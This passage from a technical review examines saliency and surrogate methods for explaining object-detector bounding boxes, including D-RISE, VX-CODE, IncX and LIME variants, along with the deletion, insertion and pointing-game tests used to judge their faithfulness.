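Neither the length nor the slope of a box's diagonal depends on where the box is. If a pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels slides 10 pixels to the right, the diagonal is still 108 pixels long with a slope of 2.5. The resulting maps can therefore explain the box's size and shape but not a shift of its centre.

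Nogueira and colleagues avoid this problem by sliding or rescaling the predicted box to make a slightly wrong one, then computing the gradient of a loss that measures the difference between the two. The resulting map shows which features favour the predicted box over the wrong one. They also ran D-RISE with box overlap alone, leaving out class similarity, and changed its masks so that fewer would completely hide a small object. Objects in KITTI cover on average a quarter as many pixels as those in Pascal VOC.

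They evaluated the maps by eye and with the pointing game, the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the box. *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods* reports these scores for KITTI:

| Method | Share of maps with the brightest pixel in the box |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76 |
| D-RISE, overlap only | 0.75 |
| D-RISE, overlap and class | 0.72 |
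| Grad-CAM, diagonal, best model | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM, slope, best model | 0.22 |
| D-RISE, predicted box against a shifted one | 0.21 |

Nogueira and colleagues prefer D-RISE to guided backpropagation despite the nearly equal scores, because D-RISE marks whole regions while guided backpropagation marks scattered dots. They also conclude that leaving out the class helps, but a gain of 0.03 is weak evidence without an estimate of its uncertainty.

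The pointing game is also a poor test of explanations of position. If a lamp post beside a pedestrian shifts the box to the left, a correct map should highlight the lamp post, but that map may fail the pointing game.

### VX-CODE and boxes that depend on several parts

The edges of a box often depend on more than one part of an object. A detector may need both ends of a surfboard to get its length right, so either end alone reveals little. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) introduces VX-CODE, a method designed for such cases. It starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch, or small group of patches, that brings the output closest to the original detection. A second version starts from the full image and removes patches.

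Choosing patches in groups can reveal joint effects. If an empty image gives a similarity of zero, either end of the surfboard alone gives 0.1, and both ends together give 0.7, the pair contributes 0.5 more than the two ends do separately. If the middle of the board alone gives 0.3, a search that adds one patch at a time picks the middle first, while a search over pairs can find the two ends at once. But the computing time rises quickly. With pairs, one explanation took 768 seconds on average, which fell to 96 seconds after Yamauchi and colleagues limited which patches and steps the search considered.

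The standard version multiplies IoU by class similarity, so it has the same ambiguity as other products. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore also use a weighted form,

$$\mathrm{IoU}^{\,1-\alpha}\cdot(\text{class similarity})^{\alpha}$$

where a value of $\alpha$ near 0 emphasises the box and a value near 1 the class. For a surfboard, the box version selected areas near the front and rear of the board, and the class version selected the rear and the sea outside the box. For an apple, the box version favoured areas near the outline, while the class version also marked other apples.

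Explaining a box's position separately from its confidence could help an engineer, as two misplaced boxes show. In one photograph, a detector drew a bicycle's box badly, and VX-CODE selected patches showing a person's face and legs. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the detector came to rely on people because bicycles in training images often have riders. In another photograph, a person's box wrongly included a chair, and the selected patches included a towel draped over the chair.

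These selections show which patches are enough to reproduce the wrong box, but not that the box would be right without them. Testing that would require hiding the rider or the towel and measuring whether the box moves towards the ground truth. The search may also miss more distant causes because, for boxes that cover up to a fifth of the image, it is limited to patches inside the box or within a surrounding margin of one-seventh of the image's width or height.

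In a test on 200 mislocalised boxes from the detector DETR, the one-patch version of VX-CODE scored 0.780 when pixels were added, against 0.766 for the best competing method (higher is better), and 0.079 against 0.120 when they were removed (lower is better). In a separate test that used IoU alone on 1,000 detections, the scores were 0.926 against 0.885 for adding pixels and 0.238 against 0.383 for removing them. VX-CODE has an advantage in such tests because it chooses patches by the same similarity that the tests measure. It also uses one ordering of patches for adding and another for removing, each suited to its own test.

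### IncX: moving a map with the box

In video, computing a new explanation for every frame takes too long. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compute a D-RISE map for the first frame only. Their method, IncX, then follows the object with a tracking algorithm and moves and stretches the map to match the detector's new box. If the box's centre moves from $c$ to $c'$ and its width changes from $w$ to $w'$, a point at horizontal position $u$ goes to

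$$u'=c'+\frac{w'}{w}\,(u-c)$$

and the vertical direction works the same way. Suppose a pedestrian's box grows from 40 to 50 pixels wide while its centre moves from 200 to 212. A bright spot at 190 then moves to 199.5.

The calculation assumes that the object is rigid, does not rotate, stays in view and has nothing in front of it. It also assumes that the detector relies on the same parts of the object from one frame to the next. A car driving straight ahead nearly meets these conditions, but a walking pedestrian does not. The assumptions also fail when a pedestrian steps behind a parked car, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

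IncX also takes the new box as given. If a passing bicycle pulls a pedestrian's box 15 pixels to the side, the map moves 15 pixels too, without showing that the bicycle caused the shift. As a partial check, IncX searches each frame for a set of highly ranked pixels that is enough for the detector to find the object again. This confirms that the marked pixels are enough for the detection, but not that they caused the box to move.

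Calderón-Peña and colleagues compared IncX with D-RISE maps computed from scratch for every frame, using three detectors and video from four driving data sets. The correlation between the two kinds of map ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The pixel sets extracted from them agreed less well, with an average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) between 0.33 and 0.71. The reported times imply that IncX was 6 to 161 times faster, and more than 100 times faster for only one of the 12 combinations of detector and data set, although Calderón-Peña and colleagues describe it as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases.

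### What the tests measure

| Work | Explanation of the box | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | One map per edge | Changes in IoU, position and size as marked pixels disappear or return |
| Nogueira and colleagues | One map for diagonal, slope, overlap or difference from a shifted box | Whether the brightest pixel lies in the box |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Patches that jointly reproduce the box | Similarity to the original detection, in one test IoU alone |
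| Calderón-Peña and colleagues | An earlier map moved with the box | Agreement with D-RISE maps, and confidence multiplied by IoU |

All four works show or score saliency maps, but none measures how well an explanation predicts how many pixels a box will shift. The random forests of Kurzidem and colleagues do make such predictions, but from scene features rather than regions of one image.

Newer work has begun to report class and position separately. In *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, and their separate scores show two patterns that a combined score would have hidden. When pixels were added to COCO images, the best method, a greedy search over 100 regions, beat D-RISE clearly on the class score (0.620 against 0.508) but only narrowly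 on IoU (0.858 against 0.840). When pixels were removed, where lower is better, the two methods were almost equal on the class score (0.088 and 0.089) but differed on IoU (0.330 against 0.364).

These scores still rate rankings of regions. *On Thin Ice* fits a local surrogate but evaluates its explanations by drops in confidence and lost detections, not by box shift. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how closely a local surrogate predicts each box coordinate, or how its fit changes with the size of the shift, though a less prominent one may exist.

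## Why local surrogates fit detectors poorly, and attempts to improve the fit

Unlike most studies of detectors, studies of image classifiers report how closely local surrogates match the model, and the match is often poor. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports an average $R^2$ of only 0.22 for LIME on a classifier of scanned documents, using SLIC, a common way of making superpixels. The match is poor partly because a weighted sum is too simple for the model's behaviour, and partly because of how the analyst makes and weights the altered copies. Both problems should affect detectors too.

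### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 if the head or the torso is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. The table compares these scores with the predictions of two linear surrogates, one that weights the four cases equally and one that uses the Shapley weighting.

| Visible parts | Detector | Equal weighting | Shapley weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
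| None | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Head | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Torso | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.9 |

Both surrogates give each part a weight of 0.45. The surrogate fitted with equal weighting has an $R^2$ of 0.67 and predicts a score of 1.125 for the unaltered pedestrian, which is impossible for a confidence score. The Shapley version is exact when both parts are visible or both are hidden, but it predicts half the actual score when only one is visible, and its $R^2$ is 0.33. Hiding the head doesn't change the detector's score as long as the torso is visible, but an engineer who read these weights would expect the score to fall by half.

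More copies would not help, because these four cases are the only ones. The effect of each part depends on whether the other is visible, which statisticians call an interaction, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent it. If $h$ and $t$ are 1 when the head and torso are visible and 0 otherwise, adding a product term gives an exact fit:

$$g(h,t)=0.9h+0.9t-0.9ht$$

Real models can show similar redundancy. *LIMEtree* describes a photograph of a husky in which one segment alone gave a probability of 77%, compared with 81% for the whole image. If other segments also raise the probability when that one is hidden, the separate effects of all the segments will add up to more than their combined effect.

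### Neighbourhoods that are too narrow or too wide

LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, on the assumption that the model behaves more simply there. In the head-or-torso example, the copies closest to the original hide one part and still score 0.9. A surrogate fitted mainly to these copies would give both parts a weight close to zero. Those weights would be correct for small changes, but they wouldn't show that the detector misses the pedestrian when both parts are hidden.

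Very narrow neighbourhoods also cause local surrogates to fail outside object detection. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) uses LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines. For one wine, reducing the neighbourhood width $\sigma$ from its default of 0.75 to 0.1 set every feature's weight to zero, and raising it to 100 changed how the features ranked.

The weights are close to zero because LIME generates its copies first and weights them afterwards. For images, even the nearest copy has one whole superpixel hidden. If there are ten superpixels and distance is the share that is hidden, this copy is at a distance of 0.1. With $\sigma=0.03$, it gets a weight of about 0.000015, compared with 1 for the original. The regression is therefore fitted almost entirely to the original image.

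Smoothed LIME (S-LIME) avoids this by hiding superpixels only partly. (Stabilized-LIME, a different method, has the same abbreviation.) Smoothed LIME draws a visibility $z_i$ between $1-\sigma$ and 1 for each superpixel and blends the superpixel with black accordingly. With $\sigma=0.1$, no superpixel loses more than a tenth of its brightness. All copies count equally, because $\sigma$ already controls how far they are from the original. If the surrogate may use every superpixel, its weights approach the model's gradient with respect to each superpixel's visibility as $\sigma$ shrinks.

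For AlexNet, a convolutional classifier, the average $R^2$ on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 was 0.84 with S-LIME and 0.55 with LIME. For VGG16, a larger network, the averages were 0.69 and 0.50. On handwritten digits, S-LIME did not improve the fit for VGG16 (0.56 against 0.57 with LIME). These figures may overstate how well both methods fit, because Gaudel and colleagues chose the $\sigma$ that gave the highest average $R^2$ on the test cases. The two methods were also fitted to different copies, and predicting the effect of slight darkening is easier than predicting the effect of removing whole regions.

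S-LIME did not help much with models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees and random forests. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so S-LIME returns weights of zero when $\sigma$ is small. Gaudel and colleagues did not test detectors, but a detector's final output also has a step at the confidence threshold. S-LIME therefore seems better suited to explaining the raw score than to explaining lost detections.

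At the other extreme, a wide neighbourhood includes many heavily altered copies. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) measured LIME's error on five tabular datasets at six widths. For a neural network that classifies wines, the RMSE was 0.064 at the narrowest width, 0.499 at LIME's default and 0.811 at the widest. The network outputs a probability, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5, lower than LIME's at the widest setting. The low error at the narrowest width is weaker evidence of a good fit, because the network's output probably varies little so close to the original.

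No single width works for every case. For three time series classified by the same deep network, Gaudel and colleagues found the best fit at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. In their tests on models whose important features were known, the width with the highest $R^2$ also tended to give the explanation that best matched those features. An analyst can therefore try several widths for each detection and compare the fit.

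### Superpixels and the number of copies

Superpixels do not always match the parts of an image a detector responds to. A pedestrian's dark trousers may share a superpixel with a shadow on the road. The surrogate then gives the trousers and the shadow a single weight, so there is no way to tell from it which of them affected the detection.

Splitting a part can also lower the fit. Suppose a detector recognises a head if at least two thirds of it is visible. If the head is one superpixel, a linear surrogate can copy this response exactly. If the algorithm cuts the head into three equal superpixels, the detector needs any two of them. This creates an interaction between the superpixels, and the best equally weighted linear fit has an $R^2$ of only 0.75.

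Telnoff and colleagues tested how segmentation affects explanations of a ResNet-50 network that sorts scanned pages into 16 categories. For invoices, budgets and forms, they compared explanations based on standard superpixels with explanations based on boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing. They measured consistency as the average rank correlation between the weights from repeated runs.

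| Regions | Surrogate's $R^2$ | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC superpixels | 0.218 | 0.792 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.389 | 0.432 |
| Text boxes | 0.557 | 0.933 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.508 | 0.975 |
| Text boxes plus 10 × 10 grid | 0.244 | 0.763 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to regions that match the structure of the page, but having fewer regions may account for much of it. The plain grid, which has only 16 regions and isn't based on the text, fits almost as well as the text boxes, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes worsened the fit.

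The text boxes did reveal a cue that the superpixels hid: many pages in this collection carry identification codes that give away their category. In a sample of 60 pages, the surrogate with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. A small cue for a detector, such as a reflective strip on a jacket, could be lost in a larger superpixel in the same way.

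More regions also require more copies. With 50 superpixels, the analyst must estimate 50 weights and an intercept to fit a linear surrogate. If the analyst uses only 51 copies, the surrogate will usually match the detector's output on all of them exactly, however the detector behaves, and a different 51 copies could give very different weights. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000 and found that explanations with many regions needed more copies to stabilize.

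The body parts that Günder and colleagues used for pedestrians are the closest equivalent detectors have to text boxes. They are few and follow the object's structure, but it is unknown whether they also improve the fit.

### Masked images that the detector has never seen

A street photograph with half its superpixels painted black is unlike anything in a detector's training data. The detector may miss a pedestrian because too many patches are black, regardless of which parts of the image they cover. If it fails whenever more than half the image is black, the effect of each superpixel depends on how many others are hidden. The masking itself therefore creates an interaction among all the superpixels.

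The colour of the mask also matters. Painting black over a torso in a black coat changes the image very little, so the surrogate gives the torso a small weight. LIMEtree examines how the masking colour affects classifiers.

An analyst can reduce the problem by hiding fewer regions at a time, filling them realistically, or darkening them only slightly, as S-LIME does. Slight darkening keeps the images plausible, but the change in score when a torso is 5% darker is weak evidence of how the score would change if a parked car hid the torso.

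### Trees and other non-linear surrogates

LIMEtree replaces the weighted sum with a regression tree that splits on whether a superpixel is visible. In the head-or-torso example, two splits are enough. The tree predicts 0.9 if the head is visible. If the head is hidden, it predicts 0.9 when the torso is visible and 0 when it is not. This fits all four cases exactly and shows that either part alone is sufficient.

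The tree in LIMEtree predicts the probabilities of several classes together, so the explanations for different classes do not contradict one another. The paper's abstract mentions object detection, but the experiments use image classifiers. A similar tree could predict a detection's score and box coordinates together. The analyst would have to rescale these outputs first, because a 10-pixel shift would otherwise outweigh a 0.1 change in score when the algorithm chooses splits.

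Trees are a poor choice when the effects are additive. If ten superpixels each contribute 0.05 to the score, a linear surrogate needs ten weights and an intercept. A tree has to split on all ten superpixels along every path, which takes 1,024 leaves.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that neither kind of surrogate is always better. They explained a neural network on eight tabular data sets, using a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree. To build the neural decision tree, they replaced an ordinary tree's yes-or-no splits with gradual ones, then adjusted all the splits together to match the network. The table shows $R^2$ for four of the data sets.

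| Data set | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |

The neural decision tree outperformed the linear model on seven of the eight data sets and did worse on Ames Housing. The data set closest to a vision task is Digits, whose columns are the pixels of tiny images of handwritten numerals. Even the best surrogate left more than 40% of the variation in Digits unexplained.

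HF-LIME, a method by Shrestha and colleagues, samples directly from the neighbourhood of interest, instead of sampling widely and weighting afterwards, and uses a spline made of connected straight segments as its surrogate. Across five tabular datasets and three types of classifier, its RMSE was on average 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an existing method that uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, had an RMSE 47% lower than LIME's. Better sampling therefore produced most of the gain, though the spline reduced the remaining error by about a third.

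This method would need changes before it could explain a detector. If each superpixel is either visible or hidden, its variable has only two values, and a straight line passes through any two points, so the spline's bends don't improve the fit. The spline model would help only if its product terms captured interactions between superpixels, or if superpixels could be partly hidden. Shrestha and colleagues leave images to future work.

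### ConceptSMILE: a recent test on images

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) reports surrogate fit for a task closer to detection. It uses photographs of the retina and two existing models that give a confidence for each of three "concepts": lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The models are MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answered a fixed text prompt. The surrogate had to predict how much each confidence changed when parts of the image were blacked out.

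They divided each of 40 photographs into about seven superpixels and made 50 masked copies of each photograph. Their main surrogate was XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, which they compared with linear models using two measures of a copy's distance from the original.

| Surrogate and distance measure | $R^2$, MedSAM | $R^2$, vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, cosine | 0.531 | 0.326 |
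| Linear, Wasserstein | 0.646 | 0.363 |
| XGBoost, cosine | 0.648 | 0.513 |
| XGBoost, Wasserstein | 0.850 | 0.507 |

XGBoost fitted better than the linear model in every comparison. For MedSAM, though, changing the linear model's distance measure improved the fit about as much as switching to XGBoost did. The averages also combine very different results. With cosine distance, $R^2$ was 0.93 for MedSAM's lesions in one data set and 0.06 for the vision-language model's blood vessels in another.

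Mollapour and colleagues do not state whether these figures come from held-out masks, which matters because boosted trees can easily memorise 50 examples. They did split the masks into training and test sets in a separate check on one photograph, with altered contrast or a simulated blink. The $R^2$ generally stayed positive for blood vessels and lesions, but on the test set it was sometimes negative for the optic disc.

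The same basic design could be used for detectors, since a change in a concept's confidence is the same kind of target as a change in a pedestrian's score, and an analyst could compare linear and boosted surrogates on it in the same way. However, the numerical results do not apply to detectors. Each model gave confidences for the same three concepts in every copy, so there was no list of boxes to match and no non-maximum suppression to cause jumps. The results also do not cover box coordinates. Seven superpixels are too coarse for a street scene, where a distant pedestrian would occupy a small part of one.

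With only seven superpixels, a surrogate isn't necessary for prediction. There are 127 combinations in which at least one superpixel is visible, so an analyst could run the detector on all of them and look up its output for any mask. A surrogate would still be useful as a summary, but a simple one is preferable for that purpose.

### A better fit is harder to read

A linear surrogate gives an engineer a short list of weights. A small decision tree is also readable, but the order of its splits can mislead. In the head-or-torso example, a tree that splits on the torso first fits just as well as one that splits on the head first, and a reader might wrongly conclude that whichever part comes first matters more. An XGBoost model, like a random forest, has too many trees to read in full.

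Flexible surrogates can also vary more between runs. On Digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.98 for the linear model and 0.82 for the neural decision tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the greater variation to the tree's greater expressive power and don't consider it a sign of inferiority. That is a fair point about fidelity, but an engineer who gets two different explanations of the same detection still has to decide which to act on.

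For pedestrians, a linear surrogate with a product term for each pair of body parts is a reasonable compromise. Six body parts form 15 pairs, so the surrogate has 22 coefficients, including the intercept, and the analyst can estimate them by running the detector on all 64 combinations of visible and hidden parts. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, which are too many to read and require far more altered copies of the image.

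### Measuring the fit on held-out copies

A flexible surrogate can match the copies used to fit it without capturing how the detector behaves. A tree with one leaf for every copy always has an $R^2$ of 1 on those copies. LIMEtree uses such full trees to guarantee fidelity but also describes them as extreme overfitting. If the detector's scores varied at random, the tree would still have an $R^2$ of 1 on the copies used to fit it, but about −1 on new ones.

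Linear surrogates overfit too, though less severely. When the scores are random, a linear surrogate with 50 weights has an average $R^2$ of 0.25 on the copies used to fit it if there are 201 of them, and 0.05 if there are 1,001. Comparing surrogates on the copies used to fit them therefore favours the most flexible one. Shrestha and colleagues avoided this by generating 50,000 samples for each comparison and measuring every surrogate's error on them.

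The analyst should split the data by mask, because 1,000 random copies of an image with seven superpixels contain many repeats, and a random split would put identical images in both the training and test sets. Choosing the neighbourhood width or the size of a tree requires a third set, because a setting picked for its high test score makes that score too optimistic. An analyst who has run every combination, as in the head-or-torso example, needs no split. No unseen masks remain, so the $R^2$ of 0.67 exactly measures how well the linear surrogate copies that detector.

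## Testing an explanation by removing the pixels it marks

Held-out copies of an image can test a linear surrogate but not a saliency map that only ranks pixels. Researchers usually test such a map by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how quickly the detection weakens. Most published claims that one explanation of a detector is more faithful than another rely on such tests. But the results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, how strong the detection was initially and which output the analyst measures.

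### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such tests for image classifiers. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Remove the top few per cent, run the model and record its score.
3. Remove the next few per cent and repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

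If $f_k$ is the score after removing a share $r_k$ of the pixels, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-r_{k-1})\,\frac{f_k+f_{k-1}}{2}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's score starts at 0.9 and the analyst removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map, the score falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which gives an area of 0.21. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which gives an area of 0.49. The first map does better because it gives higher ranks to the pixels the detector needs.

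The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the replacement can mislead the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch restored on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

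*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that deletion scores depend strongly on the fill that replaces removed pixels, while insertion scores depend on it much less. This does not make insertion more trustworthy, because it starts from an image unlike the training data and gives the best scores to maps that restore input resembling that data in the fewest steps. Fills that remove information well also make the image unlike the training data faster, so no fill is neutral.

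Deletion and insertion can favour opposite maps. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.6 if the head or the torso is visible, and adds 0.3 if the legs are visible. One map marks only the head and another marks only the legs. Hiding the head doesn't change the score, because the torso is still visible, while hiding the legs lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, so deletion favours the map that marks the legs. But showing only the head gives a score of 0.6 and showing only the legs gives 0.3, so insertion favours the map that marks the head.

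Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of the removal, retention and infidelity tests (infidelity is the squared-error measure that Sarpong and Commey describe). They argue that the tests check different claims. Removal checks whether the model depends on the marked pixels, retention checks whether those pixels are enough for the output, and infidelity checks whether the attribution values predict how much the output changes. A heatmap doesn't show which claim is intended, so the choice of test should depend on how the heatmap will be used. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether the detector will miss a pedestrian behind a parked car needs a removal test.

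### D-Deletion

For a detector, the analyst first has to decide which number to plot. Petsiuk and colleagues used the similarity score from their D-RISE method. For YOLOv3 on COCO, D-RISE and a plain gradient map had nearly equal deletion scores (0.044 and 0.046), but their insertion scores were further apart (0.562 and 0.456). Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a score equal to the IoU of the old and new boxes multiplied by the ratio of the new confidence to the old.

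Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, gave the first formal definition of a deletion score for detectors that they could find. D-Deletion is the area under the curve of

$$\max_j\;\bigl[\,p_j\cdot \mathbf 1(c_j=c_t)\cdot \mathbf 1(\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)>\gamma)\,\bigr]$$

where $p_j$, $c_j$ and $L_j$ are the score, class and position of box $j$ on the altered image, $c_t$ and $L_t$ are the class and position of the original detection, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The symbol $\mathbf 1$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, the analyst records the highest score among boxes of the right class that still overlap the original box sufficiently.

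The overlap condition matters when a scene contains several similar objects. If two pedestrians stand side by side and the analyst removes one pedestrian's pixels, a deletion score without the condition stays high because the detector still finds the other. D-Deletion applies the condition, so it falls to zero.

### The pointing game and the use of context

The pointing game checks whether a map's brightest pixel lies on the object, without removing any pixels. The energy-based variant measures the share of the map's total brightness that lies on the object. Both measure agreement with an annotator's outline, but a detector may rely on evidence outside it.

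Petsiuk, Das and Saenko give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A correct map highlights the road and loses points for it. Detectors rely on context too. On average, D-RISE maps for sinks in COCO were bright above the sink, where the tap usually is, because annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. For skis, a map highlighted the ski poles. A faithful map can therefore fail the pointing game. A method that favours the middle of the detected box, as Det-LIME does, can produce maps that pass without being faithful.

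### Rankings that change with the test

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared D-RISE and D-CLOSE with G-CAME, which builds a map from gradients and internal features and then applies a Gaussian mask to suppress the background. The comparison used the detectors YOLOX and Faster R-CNN and the data sets COCO and Pascal VOC. The table gives the results for YOLOX.

| Data set | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game |
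|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | D-CLOSE | 0.908 | 0.027 | 87.9% |
| COCO | D-RISE | 0.812 | 0.043 | 86.6% |
| COCO | G-CAME | 0.703 | 0.059 | 94.3% |
| VOC | D-CLOSE | 0.804 | 0.128 | 81.5% |
| VOC | D-RISE | 0.775 | 0.103 | 79.0% |
| VOC | G-CAME | 0.512 | 0.183 | 94.0% |

G-CAME had the best pointing-game score but the worst insertion and deletion scores, and the same was true with Faster R-CNN on both data sets. Its mask probably accounts for part of its pointing score. On VOC, D-RISE had the best deletion score for YOLOX and D-CLOSE had the best insertion score. Nguyen and colleagues also calculate an overall score by subtracting deletion from insertion, and on this score the two methods are almost equal, at 0.672 and 0.676. They call the comparison a toy experiment and report no error margins.

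Andres and colleagues trained YOLOv8 on photographs from two robot workplaces. One set shows a person beside a robotic gripper, and the team explained detections in its 18 test images. The other has only seven images of a battery being assembled, often with several identical parts in view. On the battery images, LIME scored better than D-RISE on deletion without the overlap condition (0.200 against 0.245, where lower is better), but D-RISE was clearly better on D-Deletion, which includes the condition (0.034 against 0.084). For single battery cells, D-RISE scored 0.62 without the condition, because the detector kept finding the neighbouring cells, and 0.03 with it.

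The ranking also changed with the object. On D-Deletion, LIME did better for people (0.063 against D-RISE's 0.082), while D-RISE did better for the much smaller gripper (0.006 against LIME's 0.032). Andres and colleagues suggest that superpixels suit large objects better.

Their own method, D-MFPP, hides superpixels at several scales and otherwise works like D-RISE. In the gripper set, D-MFPP had the better D-Deletion score with 500 masks (0.051 against 0.070) and D-RISE with 10,000 (0.039 against 0.047). They recommend D-MFPP when computing time is short, but D-RISE was already ahead with 1,000 masks. D-MFPP also did worse with 1,000 masks than with 500. Because the set has only 18 images, chance may explain some of these differences. In the pointing game, D-MFPP scored 100% with every number of masks, while D-RISE scored 91% to 94%.

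A third method, which slides a black window across the image, had the best D-Deletion score on the battery images. However, it produced no explanation for some large objects, and its average leaves those cases out. A fair comparison between methods requires averages that cover the same detections.

In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) tracked class confidence and IoU with the ground-truth box separately. Their method, also called EIVE, is for transformer detectors and takes its maps from the weights the detector uses to combine image features for each object. They compared it with other methods, including VPS, which hides combinations of 50 image regions. The table shows their results for Deformable-DETR on COCO.

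| Method | Insertion, class | Insertion, IoU | Deletion, class | Deletion, IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIVE | 0.387 | 0.477 | 0.321 | 0.162 | 99.6% |
| VPS | 0.310 | 0.255 | 0.314 | 0.153 | 33.2% |
| ODAM | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.332 | 0.181 | 75.1% |
| D-RISE | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.164 | 69.0% |

VPS had the best deletion scores, although two thirds of its maps peaked outside the object. The deletion scores are so close that their order means little. On insertion, VPS came second for class and last of the four methods for IoU. VPS also did better on deletion with low-light photographs. Xiang and colleagues suggest this is because methods of its kind mark wide areas that include context, so removing those areas takes away more evidence at once.

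Training that improves localisation doesn't guarantee better faithfulness either. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a brain tumour classifier for MRI scans, not on a detector. It compared a network trained normally with one trained with an extra objective that encourages the heatmap to change in the same way as the scan when the scan is flipped or cropped. The extra objective raised the pointing game from 27% to 36% and the share of the heatmap inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third removal test, which deletes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks.

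The changes in insertion and deletion scores are about as large as the variation between test groups, so the result is neither a clear improvement nor evidence of harm. The comparison also involves two different networks, and a change in deletion score can reflect the network as much as the heatmap. Akter and colleagues add that earlier work had predicted the tumour type in this data set from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A heatmap that shifts into the tumour may therefore miss some of the evidence the network uses.

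### Why weak detections get better deletion scores

The clearest evidence that a deletion score depends on more than the explanation map comes from a study of pedestrian detection. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (October 2026), Ruben Florez-Zela tested whether explanations of one detector are equally faithful on two sets of driving video, PIE and JAAD. He used YOLOv8s, trained on COCO and left unchanged, and set its confidence threshold to 0.001 to keep low-confidence detections in the study. He sampled 300 of the 4,386 correctly detected pedestrians in PIE and 300 of the 4,747 in JAAD, taking 100 from each third of the confidence range in each set.

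He cropped the image to about three times the width and height of each pedestrian's box, because otherwise the test would spend most of its deletions on background. He then compared D-RISE, using 2,000 masks and five repetitions, with EigenCAM, which summarises the strongest common pattern in one of the detector's layers and needs a single run. EigenCAM's map is not specific to a class or a detection. The deletion test blackened pixels in 25 steps and recorded confidence multiplied by IoU with the original box. (The text of the paper gives the largest share removed as 50% and a table gives it as 30%, so the absolute areas are hard to compare with other work.)

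The next table shows the mean results for D-RISE. The starting response is the confidence times IoU on the crop before any deletion.

| Confidence group | PIE, starting response | PIE, deletion area | JAAD, starting response | JAAD, deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.229 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.434 | 0.063 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.161 |

A smaller area under the curve is supposed to mean a more faithful map, but the area also depends on the detector's starting score. If one curve starts at 0.2 and another at 0.8, and both fall in the same proportions, the second area is four times the first even though the two maps are equally good. The smaller areas for weak detections, which worry safety engineers most, are therefore largely due to lower starting scores and are not good evidence that the explanations are better.

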